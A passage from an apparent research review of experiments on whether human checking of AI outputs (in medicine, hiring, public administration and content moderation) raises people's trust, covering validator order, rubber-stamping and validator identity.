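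The result for administrative AI suggests that validation may not close the gap. A doctor who uses AI only for administration has no AI diagnosis to check, yet trustworthiness fell by 0.22 points, nearly as much as the 0.26 for diagnostic AI. So patients probably aren't worried only about AI mistakes that the doctor fails to catch. Reis and colleagues suggest that patients may also expect less contact with the doctor, worse data protection and higher costs. Carefully reviewing an AI's diagnosis wouldn't address these concerns.

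### Why one gap is three times the other

Both experiments recruited Americans from the same platform, about seven months apart, so the difference between 0.3 and 0.9 probably comes from what participants read.

One difference between the studies is the baseline. Half of Chen and Cui's comparison group had read that Doctor M used no AI, while the baseline advertisement in the 2025 experiment by Reis and colleagues didn't mention AI. If we compare only with the profile that didn't mention AI, Chen and Cui's gap in intention to seek help shrinks from a d of about 1.0 to about 0.7. The closest measure in the advertisement experiment is willingness to make an appointment, where the gap was about 0.4 for diagnostic and therapeutic AI. The baseline therefore seems to account for roughly half of the difference between the two studies on these measures.

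The prominence of the AI may explain some of the rest. Doctor M's profile was so short that the sentence about AI was a large part of what participants knew about the doctor. It also named ChatGPT, which most people know as a general chatbot, not a medical tool. Chen and Cui suspect that patients question the judgement of doctors who use such tools. Patients would probably react less if they had known their doctor for years and heard in passing that the clinic's software flags unusual blood tests, but neither experiment tested this.

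It isn't clear why stating that the doctor didn't use AI raised the intention to seek help from 0.50 to 0.63. By mid-2024, participants may have assumed that an ordinary doctor used some AI, in which case the profile that didn't mention AI was already partly a hybrid condition. Or the statement may have reminded participants of AI and made a doctor who didn't use it look better by comparison.

Thinking about AI doesn't always make people favour humans, though. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Those who first thought about AI became more critical of human decision-makers, and those who first thought about discrimination by human recruiters worried less about discrimination by AI. People may associate human recruiters with prejudice and human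 doctors with care, so comparison with AI could hurt recruiters and help doctors. How much less people trust human-validated AI than a human working without AI depends partly on how researchers describe that human.

### Patients in Utrecht

*The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* (Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues, 2024) found no significant overall difference in trust between physicians who used AI support and physicians who worked alone. In April 2019, 398 current and former patients of a Dutch university hospital each read one of two cases, which the researchers had written with the hospital's physicians. Participants imagined being either the parents of a baby in intensive care with possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection (high risk), or a patient with rheumatoid arthritis (low risk). In each case, a physician recommended a treatment, either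 alone or with the support of an AI system, and participants rated the physician's competence, integrity and benevolence on seven-point scales.

In the arthritis case, the median on all three scales was 6.0 with or without AI. In the sepsis case, median competence was 5.8 without AI and 5.6 with it (p = 0.16), and median integrity was 6.3 without AI and 6.0 with it (p = 0.06).

This is weak evidence of equal trust. With about 92 people in each sepsis group, the margin of error on d is roughly ±0.3, so the experiment would miss a true gap of 0.3 about half the time. The test statistics Zondag and colleagues report imply a gap of about 0.3 for integrity and 0.2 for competence, similar to those in the American advertisement experiment. Only the arthritis case looks like a real exception, with gaps of about 0.1 or less.

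In the sepsis case, women rated the physician with AI significantly lower on competence and integrity, while men did not. The group that read about AI happened to contain more men (57% against 42%), which would have hidden part of the effect if the difference between men and women is real. That difference may not be real, because testing five participant characteristics in both cases made a chance finding fairly likely. Chen and Cui also found no such difference among more than four times as many people.

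| Experiment | What the physician did | Measure | Shortfall against physician alone (d) | Approximate margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Checked the AI's recommendations and decided | Trust in a form of care | 0.3 | ±0.2 |
| Reis and colleagues, 2025 | Used AI for diagnosis | Trustworthiness | 0.3 | ±0.2 |
| Chen and Cui | Used AI to evaluate symptoms and choose treatment | Professional trust | 0.9 | ±0.1 |
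| Zondag and colleagues, sepsis | Recommended treatment with AI support | Competence | 0.2 | ±0.3 |
| Zondag and colleagues, arthritis | Recommended treatment with AI support | Competence | 0.1 | ±0.3 |

Patients may be willing to accept care that involves AI even if they trust it less and would prefer a doctor who doesn't use AI. Chen and Cui cite an earlier survey in which 94% of patients would accept AI assistance in skin cancer screening, compared with 41% for AI alone. *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, a survey of men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer, found that the same patients trusted AI less than physicians and were willing to accept care that involved it.

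### When people can read the advice

Participants who rate a doctor's profile or advertisement have little to judge besides the statement about AI, but *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) gave its participants actual advice. In July 2025, 1,502 US adults read conversations in which someone asked whether to eat eggs while trying to lower their cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze their eggs. The advice came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. For the first two questions, half the participants read advice that matched common expectations, and half read accurate advice that went against them, such as eating full-fat dairy and cutting carbohydrates to lower cholesterol.

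Averaged over those two questions, participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5, the AI nurse's at 3.13 and ChatGPT's at 3.21. Advice that matched expectations scored 3.46, and advice that went against them scored 3.12. Source and content each accounted for about 3% of the variation in credibility ratings once the other factors were set aside. Content had a larger effect than source only on whether participants thought the person should take the advice, where it accounted for 5% and source for 1%. Landrum and colleagues' conclusion that the content of a message matters more than its source therefore fits only that second measure.

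The experiment had no hybrid condition, so it can't show how people would rate an AI's advice after a nurse had approved it. The AI scored 0.3 to 0.4 points below the human nurse on credibility, which is roughly the gap a validator would have to close. Participants marked down surprising recommendations about as much when they came from the human nurse as when they came from an AI, which is a reason to doubt that a human's name would protect such advice. A clinic whose AI recommends something patients find odd might therefore gain more by explaining the recommendation than by adding a reviewer. But the source still matters when people can read the advice, because participants in the 2024 digital advice experiments read the full answers and still rated the hybrid version below the human one.

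### Outside medicine

In a survey experiment reported in *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Orbán and Stefkovics, 2025), 2,100 people in Hungary rated hypothetical decisions about a medical diagnosis, a hire, a car purchase and a financial investment. One group read about decisions with human involvement, and the other about decisions with "AI-based Automated Decision-Making". Averaged over the four areas, trust was about 5.1 with humans and 4.6 with AI, an effect size (d) of roughly 0.3. Trust was higher with humans in every area except investment.

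The 0.3 gap matches the medical experiments, but it may not measure the same thing. Orbán and Stefkovics describe the second group's decisions as supported by AI in one place and as made by AI in another. If respondents imagined an AI deciding alone, the gap compares AI alone with a human, and respondents might have trusted a validated AI more.

The investment result is also hard to reconcile with a survey of Hungarians. Origo's *Egyre több magyar bízza pénzügyeit a mesterséges intelligenciára* (2026) reports a representative Ipsos survey in which 64% of Hungarian respondents would rather turn to a human adviser for a major financial decision and 5% would rather use AI. It also reports that 35% would follow an AI's investment recommendation only if a financial professional confirmed it, though this figure seems to come from a separate question. OVB, which commissioned the survey, sells financial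 advice, so it has an interest in these numbers. Both results could still be right, because the Ipsos survey put humans and AI side by side, while each person in the experiment saw only one version.

### Who goes first

A doctor can use AI as a second opinion or review a diagnosis the AI has made. Only the second arrangement is validation in the strict sense, and few of these experiments describe it. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* surveyed 524 US adults in November 2025 about whom they would trust most for a complex diagnosis. Most (62.8%) chose a doctor relying only on their own expertise, 26.7% chose a doctor who makes the diagnosis and then uses AI to confirm it, and 7.8% chose an AI that makes the diagnosis and a doctor who reviews and confirms it.

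They may worry that a doctor who sees the AI's answer first will simply agree with it. In the same survey, 81% were very or extremely concerned that future doctors would rely on AI without questioning its results.

The survey doesn't measure how much less people trust reviewed AI, because it asked only for each person's favourite. Someone who picked the doctor working alone might trust a reviewed AI diagnosis almost as much. The respondents were also a convenience sample, two thirds of them men. Still, Schaffernak and colleagues similarly found that AI support was more acceptable when the physician's independence remained visible, or when the AI helped with analysis rather than the decision itself.

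## What must the human do for the validation to raise trust?

The human should examine every case and make the final decision. If the AI proposes an answer, people trust the result more when the human reached a judgement before seeing it. Validation helps much less when the human can overrule the AI but rarely looks at a case. Only a few experiments have varied the human's role, though, and some of them measured fairness or choices instead of trust.

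### A human somewhere in the process

Ashoori and Weisz concluded in 2019 that people want a human somewhere in the process, either to train the AI or to make the decision. When an AI made the decision alone, participants rated the process 0.2 to 0.4 points higher, on four-point scales, if a team of data scientists had trained the model than if software had built it automatically. When a human made the decision, who had trained the model made no difference to trustworthiness.

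The evidence for this is thin. Averaged over the other features, trustworthiness was 2.3 with a human decider and 2.2 with an AI, which isn't a significant difference. The result about training is an interaction (the effect of one feature depends on another), and its p-value for trustworthiness was 0.05. Ashoori and Weisz tested all 21 pairs of the seven features in the scenarios, so chance alone would produce about one such result on each scale. A description of how the model's makers had trained and tested it had a much clearer effect, raising trustworthiness from 2.0 to 2.4.

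Data scientists who train a model never see the prison sentence it recommends for a particular defendant, so they can't validate that recommendation. If the result is real, it shows that people are reassured that humans made the model, which is different from valuing a human check of its output.

### Checking every case or only some

*Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) compared two amounts of human checking. The study recruited 1,598 Americans through Mechanical Turk, who each read about three government decisions: whether police should search everyone in a small area for weapons, which applicants a school should admit, and where an immigration officer should place refugees so that they find work.

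Each participant read about one procedure, which applied to all three decisions. In the human-only procedure, an official analysed the case material and decided. In the machine-only procedure, an algorithm did both, and no official could override it. In two hybrid procedures, the algorithm presented its assessment and the official had discretion over the decision. Under strong involvement, the official always did a separate in-depth analysis, and the decision never rested on the algorithm alone. Under weak involvement, the decision usually rested on the algorithm alone, and the official did a separate analysis only in some cases.

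Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how fair the procedure was and how accurate they expected its assessment to be.

| Procedure | Fairness, all decisions | Policing | School admissions | Refugee placement | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong involvement | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| Weak involvement | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 5.01 |
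| Machine alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.83 |

Perceived fairness was 0.20 points higher with weak human involvement than with the machine alone, and 0.56 points higher with strong involvement. These differences are d values of 0.13 and 0.36, using the standard deviation of about 1.55 that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assumed in their calculations. An official who looked at some cases therefore added about a third as much perceived fairness as one who looked at all of them.

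The 0.20 gain over the machine is probably real but small. The main test (p = 0.031) treated each person's three ratings as if they came from three people, which exaggerates certainty. A regression that accounted for the repeated ratings still found a difference (p = 0.017). The gain was about the same size in policing and refugee placement separately, but was not statistically significant in either.

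Moving from the machine alone to weak involvement gives the official the power to override the algorithm and an occasional look at the evidence. Moving from weak to strong involvement leaves that power unchanged and adds only the work of analysing every case, yet it raised perceived fairness by 0.36 points. The power to override can have added at most 0.20 points here, less than the work did. Kares and colleagues suggested after their shortlist experiments that any kind of human contribution might be enough to raise trust. The fairness results here suggest that a token contribution raises perceived fairness a little and a real one raises it considerably more.

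Strong involvement also scored 0.31 points above the human alone, whereas in most of the medical experiments a doctor who used AI scored below one who didn't. One possible reason is that officials under strong involvement were described as doing everything that officials working alone did, with the algorithm as an addition, while someone who reads that a doctor "uses AI" may suspect that the doctor does less. The advantage also came largely from policing, where participants rated a police officer's unaided judgement as no fairer than the machine's. In school admissions, the difference between strong involvement and a human alone was 0.14 and not significant.

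Expected accuracy explains part of the ranking. Participants thought strong involvement would be the most accurate procedure, which accounted for a considerable part of its lead over the human alone. But expected accuracy doesn't explain the machine's low score, because participants expected the machine to be about as accurate as the human (4.83 against 4.90) and still found it less fair.

The near tie between weak involvement and a human alone may be out of date, because Hermstrüwer and Langenbach published their results just before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 people in Switzerland in early 2022 and a similar number in the summer of 2023. They asked how much control humans should have over several kinds of decisions, with four options from human-only decisions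 to fully autonomous AI. Support for human-only decisions rose from 18% to 26%. This suggests weak involvement may have lost ground to a human alone, but the survey covers a different country and stops in 2023, so it doesn't show how Americans would rate weak involvement now.

### Deciding, supervising and signing

Job seekers seem to care a great deal about whether a human decides and much less about what the AI does beforehand. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which one in each pair they would prefer to be evaluated by. The systems varied at random in who decided, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what applicants could do about a rejection.

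| Change in the system | Effect on the chance that people choose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +29 |
| AI screens applicants first and a human decides, instead of AI deciding alone | +26 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +29 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection, if the applicant asks | +16 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +13 |
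| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +13 |
| Someone independent audits the system for bias | +7 |

In the British permit experiment by Horvath and colleagues, giving humans 75% of a visa decision added only 4 points. Hiring differs from issuing permits, and the experiments took place more than six years apart, but the wording probably also matters. An applicant who reads "human decides" knows who has the final word, which isn't clear from a 75% share. "AI decides alone" also rules out any administrator, whereas even the fully automated British option included one.

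Human involvement may raise trust less when the human only supervises the AI than when the human makes the decision. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) described loan decisions to 267 people and found no evidence that human oversight made them seem fairer, although the chance to contest a decision did. Wang and colleagues suggest that their result differs partly because they specified who decides instead of who supervises. But they also had people choose between systems side by side, which tends to make a human's presence seem more important, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of supervising instead of deciding.

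The job seekers also valued the right to ask a human for a second look, and valued it about equally whether a human or the AI had made the first decision. They also wanted it about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they wanted a second look only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher error rate, although the description never stated how often a second look changes the result.

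*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested the effect of a human whose only visible act was to sign a letter. The 4,250 participants, chosen to match the German population in age, gender and education, read letters in which authorities turned down an asylum seeker's transfer, a daycare place and a university application. Half saw letters with a human signature, and the other half saw unsigned letters stating that the decision was entirely automated. The experiment had no hybrid condition, so it doesn't repeat the earlier comparison of weak and strong involvement.

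When the letter gave no reasons, the signed version scored 0.58 points higher for fairness than the automated one on a seven-point scale. When it explained how the rule applied to the particular case, for example that the daycare centres the mother had chosen had no free places, the gap shrank to about 0.2. Specific reasons raised the fairness rating of the automated letters by 1.2 points. According to Henning and Langenbach's estimates, an automated letter with specific reasons therefore scored about 0.6 points higher than a signed letter with none.

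Saying only that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations" had a much smaller effect. It raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points for both automated and signed letters and did not narrow the gap between them. An organisation that can't have a person carefully check every case may therefore do better to explain each decision properly than to add a signature, at least if it wants people to find the decision fair.

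### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A doctor who examines every case may still see the AI's answer from the start. Schaffernak and colleagues tested whether patients mind. In their first experiment, 489 people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye clinic, including a screening for diabetic eye damage and an emergency with a detached retina. In every version, the doctor looked at images of the retina and made the final diagnosis. One group read that the doctor used no AI, another that an AI highlighted features in the images, and a third that the AI also suggested a preliminary diagnosis, which the doctor reviewed.

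Trust in the decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 when the AI highlighted features, and 5.00 when it suggested a diagnosis. Only the last arrangement, which people trusted least, counts as validation in the strict sense, because the AI gave an answer for the doctor to approve or reject. However, the experiment didn't test AI alone, so the doctor's review may still have added a lot of trust compared with an unchecked AI.

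When Schaffernak and colleagues asked participants to explain their views in their own words, many worried that the AI would bias the doctor. One imagined a stressed or irritable doctor who simply passes on the AI's recommendation to get through the work. Another wanted the doctor to offer a diagnosis first "and not be primed by the AI's suggestion." The researchers describe a "double curse" for AI that suggests diagnoses, in which people expect it to be wrong more often than a doctor and expect its mistakes to do more harm because the doctor may adopt them.

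A second experiment, with 570 people, tested the arrangement these participants had asked for. In some versions the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, and in others the doctor gave an assessment before consulting the AI.

| What the doctor did | Trust in the decisions | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Used no AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Saw features highlighted by AI together with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
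| Judged first, then saw the highlighted features | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Saw the AI's suggested diagnosis together with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Judged first, then saw the suggested diagnosis | 5.35 | 5.67 |

When the AI suggested a diagnosis, having the doctor judge first raised trust by 0.48 points (Cohen's d was about 0.5, calculated on each person's average over the four visits). When the AI only highlighted features, the order made no difference. This fits the participants' explanation, since a highlighted blood vessel can't replace the doctor's thinking the way a finished diagnosis can. Judging first brought trust back to at least the level of a doctor without AI, though the 0.18-point lead over that doctor isn't significant.

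The order had less effect on willingness to follow the advice, which was 0.29 points higher when the doctor judged first, a difference that also wasn't significant. All four visits ended with a worrying result that needed treatment, and most people would probably accept treatment then even if they doubted how the doctor had reached the diagnosis.

It's unclear how much of the gain in trust comes from the doctor's independence and how much from the patient hearing about it, because the doctor in these stories told the patient the first assessment before turning to the AI. One participant wrote that the AI wasn't unsettling, but only because the doctors had stated their diagnosis beforehand. A doctor who makes the first assessment privately and reports only the final result might gain no extra trust. Most participants were employees studying part-time, and their average age was 25, so older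 eye patients may react differently.

Judging first may also protect doctors who disagree with the AI. Schaffernak and colleagues cite a malpractice experiment in which laypeople were harsher on a doctor who had rejected correct AI advice if the doctor had read the scan only once, with the advice in view, than if the doctor had also read it before seeing the advice. But judging first takes more time, which reduces the efficiency for which clinics buy these systems.

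In *Who should be first?*, Jiang, Qin and colleagues (2023) studied personnel decisions made in stages. When a human came first and an AI second, people thought the AI had more power than its abilities justified. This seems to contradict the eye doctor result, but an AI that comes second in such a process gets the last word, whereas the eye doctor judged first and also decided last. Both results make sense if people want a human to form an independent view and to keep the final decision. The job seekers' slight preference for "AI suggests, human decides" over "AI screens applicants first" fits too, since screening lets the AI make some of the decisions.

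### Do people notice rubber-stamping?

Rubber-stamping means approving AI outputs without examining them independently. People notice it when a description spells it out. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach came close to describing it in their weak version, where the official usually let the algorithm's assessment stand. Participants rated this 0.36 points less fair than an official who always did a separate analysis. In school admissions, they also rated it significantly less fair than a human alone (4.86 against 5.15).

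Averaged over the three decisions, though, participants rated an official who usually follows the algorithm (weak involvement) about as fair as one who decides alone. This was partly because they expected the algorithm to make the official's decisions slightly more accurate. When the researchers held expected accuracy constant, weak involvement scored slightly below the human alone, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. They didn't test an official who approves everything unread. That official's rating would probably fall between those of the machine and weak involvement, which are only 0.20 points apart.

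People seem worse at working out for themselves that a check is missing. If an AI screens applicants first, no human sees the ones it rejects, so the human who decides among the rest can't correct a wrongful rejection. Yet Wang and colleagues found that job seekers had just a 3-percentage-point preference for a system in which the AI only makes suggestions. The preference was no stronger when the AI wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants than when it rejected 10%. It seems more likely that job seekers read "human decides" and assumed that a human would see their application than that they understood the difference and didn't mind.

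People can miss even an explicit description of the human's role. In the second eye-clinic experiment, Schaffernak and colleagues asked participants who had read about a doctor with AI whether the doctor had given an assessment before seeing the AI's output. About one in five of those who had passed the earlier checks answered incorrectly, although the answer was in the story and they had just read it four times. The researchers had deliberately avoided drawing attention to the point. Patients who skim a leaflet in a waiting room would probably miss it more often.

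A description of validation should therefore state that a person examines every case and can reject the AI's answer. If the AI proposes a diagnosis or a decision, the description should add that the person makes their own judgment before seeing the AI's. BetterTogether, the hospital whose doctors review DocBot's plans, could tell patients, "Your doctor examines you and writes down a plan before reading DocBot's, and your doctor makes the final decision." That would probably earn more trust than "Doctors oversee DocBot." But no experiment has tested these elements one at a time in a single description, and more detail doesn't guarantee an effect. Zysk and colleagues' participants relied more on advice about job applicants after reading only that an experienced colleague had verified it, while readers of online medical advice didn't view it more favorably when told a licensed doctor had revised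 it.

Patients may also want to know whether the validator can catch mistakes. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 94% of respondents said a doctor's formal training in the AI's limitations and errors was essential or very important for their trust. Almost anyone asked directly whether training matters would agree, so the figure doesn't show that mentioning the training would change how much people trust a diagnosis.

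Organisations with weak checks have a reason to describe them vaguely. If patients react like Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants, a company that says physicians review only a sample of prescriptions, as in the last phase of Utah's renewal pilot, will gain little more trust than one that admits no physician is involved. A vaguer description lets patients imagine that a physician reads every renewal.

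## Does it matter who validates, and who is asked to trust?

Who validates an AI's output matters a good deal. If people don't trust the validator or the validator's institution, the check adds little trust and may reduce it. People also differ in how much they trust humans and machines to begin with. Few experiments have varied the validator while keeping the AI's output the same, so most of the evidence comes from studies that compare human advisers or officials with machines.

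### Experts, novices and journalists

Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, had people judge simulated medical X-rays online with the help of an adviser. Some participants were told the adviser was an AI, others a human expert, and others a human novice. The adviser made no mistakes at first, then some, then none again.

Participants reported the most trust in the expert, less in the AI and the least in the novice, and rated the advisers' reliability in the same order. This contradicts the older idea of a "perfect automation schema", in which people expect machines to be almost flawless and so trust them more than humans until the machines fail. Participants forgave mistakes about equally, whoever made them.

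That ranking applies only to attitudes. Rieger and colleagues found that trust, as shown in participants' behaviour, built up, fell after the mistakes and recovered, but they report no difference between the three advisers. An expert's name might therefore improve ratings without making people follow the advice more often, as happened with the hiring shortlists Kares and colleagues tested.

If the ranking carries over to validators, a specialist's approval of an AI's reading would reassure patients, but a trainee's would add little, because patients would think the AI more reliable than the trainee. The phrase "reviewed by a human" covers both, though people who read it probably picture someone competent. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) found, in three experiments on loans, X-rays and industrial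 process control, that people trusted human support more than an AI or a conventional decision support system, whatever the task.

A specialist's approval of AI advice on an X-ray might do less to persuade a doctor than a patient, because doctors can check the advice against the image themselves and know from experience that colleagues make mistakes. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, radiologists and less specialised physicians both rated advice on X-rays higher when it came from an AI than from a human expert.

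One small experiment varied the description of the validator. Paraschou, Karamanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Ties of Trust*, showed 29 people in Greece two charts of how polarising politicians' speeches were, both based on ChatGPT's analysis. They told 14 people that the charts used different ChatGPT methods, and told the other 15 that humans had validated the second chart. Everyone rated the second chart's accuracy from 1 to 5, then rated it again after learning that data journalists had validated it.

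| Group | First chart | Second chart | Second chart, validated by data journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard only of ChatGPT at first | 2.86 | 3.50 | 3.86 |
| Heard that humans validated the second chart | 2.93 | 3.93 | 3.93 |

The second group rated the "human-validated" second chart a full point above the first chart, but the first group also preferred the second chart, by 0.64 points, without being told that a human had validated it. Most of the full-point gap therefore isn't due to validation. The better estimate of the effect is the difference between the two groups' ratings of the second chart, which is 0.43 points, with a margin of error of about 0.45. The first group's rating later rose by a similar 0.36 points, though some of that may come from seeing the chart again.

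Learning that the validators were data journalists did not increase trust among people who already knew that humans had checked the chart. Interviews with ten of the participants suggest this was because they recognised the journalists' expertise but suspected them of political bias. They did not raise this worry about the political scientists who had also worked on the tool. One interviewee thought that a machine could judge politics more objectively than any human. A gain in trust from expertise and a loss from suspected bias plausibly cancelled out. The experiment had few participants, most of them students, so it can't show that naming a profession never helps.

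### When people distrust the institution

Participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment on government decisions rated a police officer's unaided judgement no fairer than an algorithm's. Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, found that such comparisons depend on who the officers are and who is rating them. They started from the theory of representative bureaucracy, which holds that citizens think better of public services when officials share their background.

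In December 2019, 394 Americans (116 Black and 278 white) read an invented news story about a dangerous intersection where the local government would either post a police officer or install a red-light camera. A photo beside the story showed two Black officers or two white ones. Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, a French summary of the experiment, gives the results for Black participants:

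| Black participants who | Photo of Black officers | Photo of white officers |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the camera | 43% | 59% |
| Rated the camera favourably on fairness and personal preference | 45% | 69% |
| Ranked the chance of a search among the two main factors in fairness | 16% | 36% |

The photo made no significant difference to white participants. If about 58 Black participants saw each version, the margin of error on the differences among them is around 17 percentage points. The 24-point gap in the second row is probably not due to chance, but the 16-point gap in the first could be, although it is reported as significant in the summary.

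The last row may explain the preference, since an officer at an intersection can decide to search a car and a camera can't. These participants had reason to fear how officers would use that discretion, though people usually count it as an advantage of human decisions because it lets an official consider unusual circumstances. Miller and Keiser didn't include an officer who reviews the camera's pictures before anyone gets a ticket. Black drivers might mind such a reviewer much less than an officer at the intersection, since the reviewer never meets them.

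In a less confrontational service, people seem to have no clear preference between an unrepresentative official and a machine. Gaozhao and Wright (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, asked Americans to choose between reviewers of welfare applications, who were either AI systems or officials with varying characteristics. Black participants preferred a Black official to the AI, but had no clear preference between the AI and other officials. Participants of all races thought the AI was more efficient than officials but less able to treat applicants equitably.

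Human involvement lowered perceived legitimacy in a study of China's COVID-19 Health Code, which combined an algorithm's assessment of each person's infection risk with officials' discretion. *Power in the Loop* (2026), a conference paper, covers people the system quarantined although they were confident they posed no risk. Respondents judged the decision as one made either by a big-data model alone or by an algorithmic process with a human involved. They were less likely to call it reasonable when officials had taken part, even after the researchers controlled for trust in local and central government.

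Ethnic minorities, women and people with a rural hukou (the household registration that limits access to services in cities) were especially likely to find the fully automated decision more legitimate. Communist Party members tended toward the opposite view. The researchers think this is because disadvantaged groups expect officials to discriminate against them, while Party members expect to benefit from officials' flexibility.

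Citizens also had concrete reasons to be suspicious. Thornton, a scholar of Chinese politics, writes that people in the city of Zhengzhou accused the authorities in 2022 of using the app as a "good citizen certificate". One resident filed a petition after officials wrongly switched their code for three days, and the city's discipline committee later removed an official from office.

Another possible reason for the result is that all the respondents were judging a decision they believed to be wrong. An algorithm that makes a mistake may simply lack information, but an official who reviews the case and lets the mistake stand has failed at a validator's job. People in a democracy might react the same way, and since every respondent lived under the same government, the study can't isolate the effect of authoritarian rule. But a general dislike of uncorrected mistakes wouldn't explain why Party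 members and ethnic minorities disagreed. The American red-light experiment suggests that people in a democracy can also prefer a machine to an official whose discretion they fear.

Distrusting an institution doesn't always lead people to trust AI more, because the institution usually chooses and runs the AI. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a review of economic experiments, lists distrust of institutions among the reasons people underuse AI that would benefit them. People who think a welfare office is hostile may expect its software to be hostile too. Having a human involved may not be enough to make people accept a result that looks biased, such as the mostly male shortlists in Kares and colleagues' experiments.

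### People who distrust other people

Some people distrust humans in general. In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2024) told 676 Americans that they were helping to test a system for moderating social media. Participants saw a post and learned whether it had been flagged as hate speech or a sign of suicidal thoughts, and whether an AI, a human or both had made that decision.

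People who distrusted other humans trusted the AI's classifications more, apparently because they saw machines as accurate and free of ideological bias. Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence* reports that conservatives also trusted AI moderation more, which the researchers suggest may reflect distrust of mainstream media and social media companies. Experienced users of information technology trusted it less because they believed machines miss the nuances of language. Molina suggests stressing human involvement to people who think poorly of machines, and the AI's accuracy to people who think well of them.

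These are correlations, and participants described their attitudes after seeing the moderation system at work, which may have influenced their answers. The finding also concerns trust in AI moderation, not how much trust a human moderator adds for each kind of person. A human check plausibly adds less trust for people who distrust humans, but that is an inference.

The American health advice experiment by Landrum and colleagues supports the inference, because its participants rated either a human nurse or an AI. The more sceptical people were of medicine, the more competent they thought the AI nurse and the less competent they thought the human one. For the most sceptical patients, a nurse's approval might count against an AI's advice. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (Galindez-Acosta, 2025), a much smaller study of 55 undergraduates, found that students who trusted peers, adults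 and priests less were more likely to choose AI for guidance.

### Does everyday use of AI change the effect of a human check?

Using AI more could shrink the effect, since people who already trust AI as much as a human need less reassurance. It could also enlarge the effect if people learn from experience how often AI is wrong. No experiment seems to have repeated the same comparison of checked and unchecked AI outputs over several years, so the evidence is indirect.

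*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 effects from 76,142 people over two decades, found that consumers responded slightly less favourably to AI than to the alternative (average d = 0.21). The gap narrowed over time, and in the most recent years was close to zero for judgements of performance and competence. If this trend continues, a validator will have less trust to win back, at least on those measures.

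Comparisons between countries show the opposite. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), another meta-analysis, found stronger aversion to AI in countries with high levels of education and internet use. These countries also tend to have well-trained doctors and reliable officials, so people there may be comparing AI with better humans rather than distrusting it more.

Baumann and colleagues surveyed people in Switzerland before and after ChatGPT's release. Support for letting an AI decide, with a human always checking the decision and intervening if necessary, fell from 30% in early 2022 to 26% in mid-2023, while support for excluding AI grew. Support for humans deciding with AI advice barely changed (42% to 41%), and support for AI deciding alone didn't change significantly (8% to 7%). So people who became warier of AI during the boom didn't turn to human checking as a compromise.

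These results reflect publicity more than experience, since only 15% of the respondents in 2023 used ChatGPT regularly. Age mattered little. People aged 40 to 64 found AI decisions less acceptable than people under 40 did, by 0.23 points on a five-point scale in 2022 and 0.05 in 2023. People over 65 didn't differ significantly from those under 40 in either year. *But it sounded confident* (2026), an experiment on medical advice from chatbots, also found no significant effect of age, or of having used a chatbot for medical advice before. It did find that inaccurate advice lowered trust by about 2 points.

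Using AI for a task can change whether people prefer it to a human, but perhaps only for that kind of task. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), researchers assigned people to a month of daily conversations with an AI about personal topics, non-personal topics, or whatever they liked. In the personal group, the share who preferred to discuss personal matters with a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3%, and the share who preferred an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% (some evidently chose both). In the non-personal group, the preference for AI barely changed, from 20.2% to 19.0%. The groups' preferences differed at the start, but the drop in preference for a human was still significantly larger in the personal group after the researchers adjusted for this. So someone who uses AI at work every day may still want a doctor to check an AI's diagnosis.

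Heavy AI users still respond to human involvement. The participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026), who used AI often and considered themselves knowledgeable about it, judged arguments with different source labels. They trusted arguments labeled "Human+AI" 0.46 points more than those labeled "AI", which closed about 60% of the 0.76-point gap between AI and human. The label "AI with human assistance" raised trust by only 0.13 points, which isn't significant. However, only 67% of the people who saw that label later identified it correctly, against 88% for "Human+AI", so some of them may not have noticed that a human was involved.

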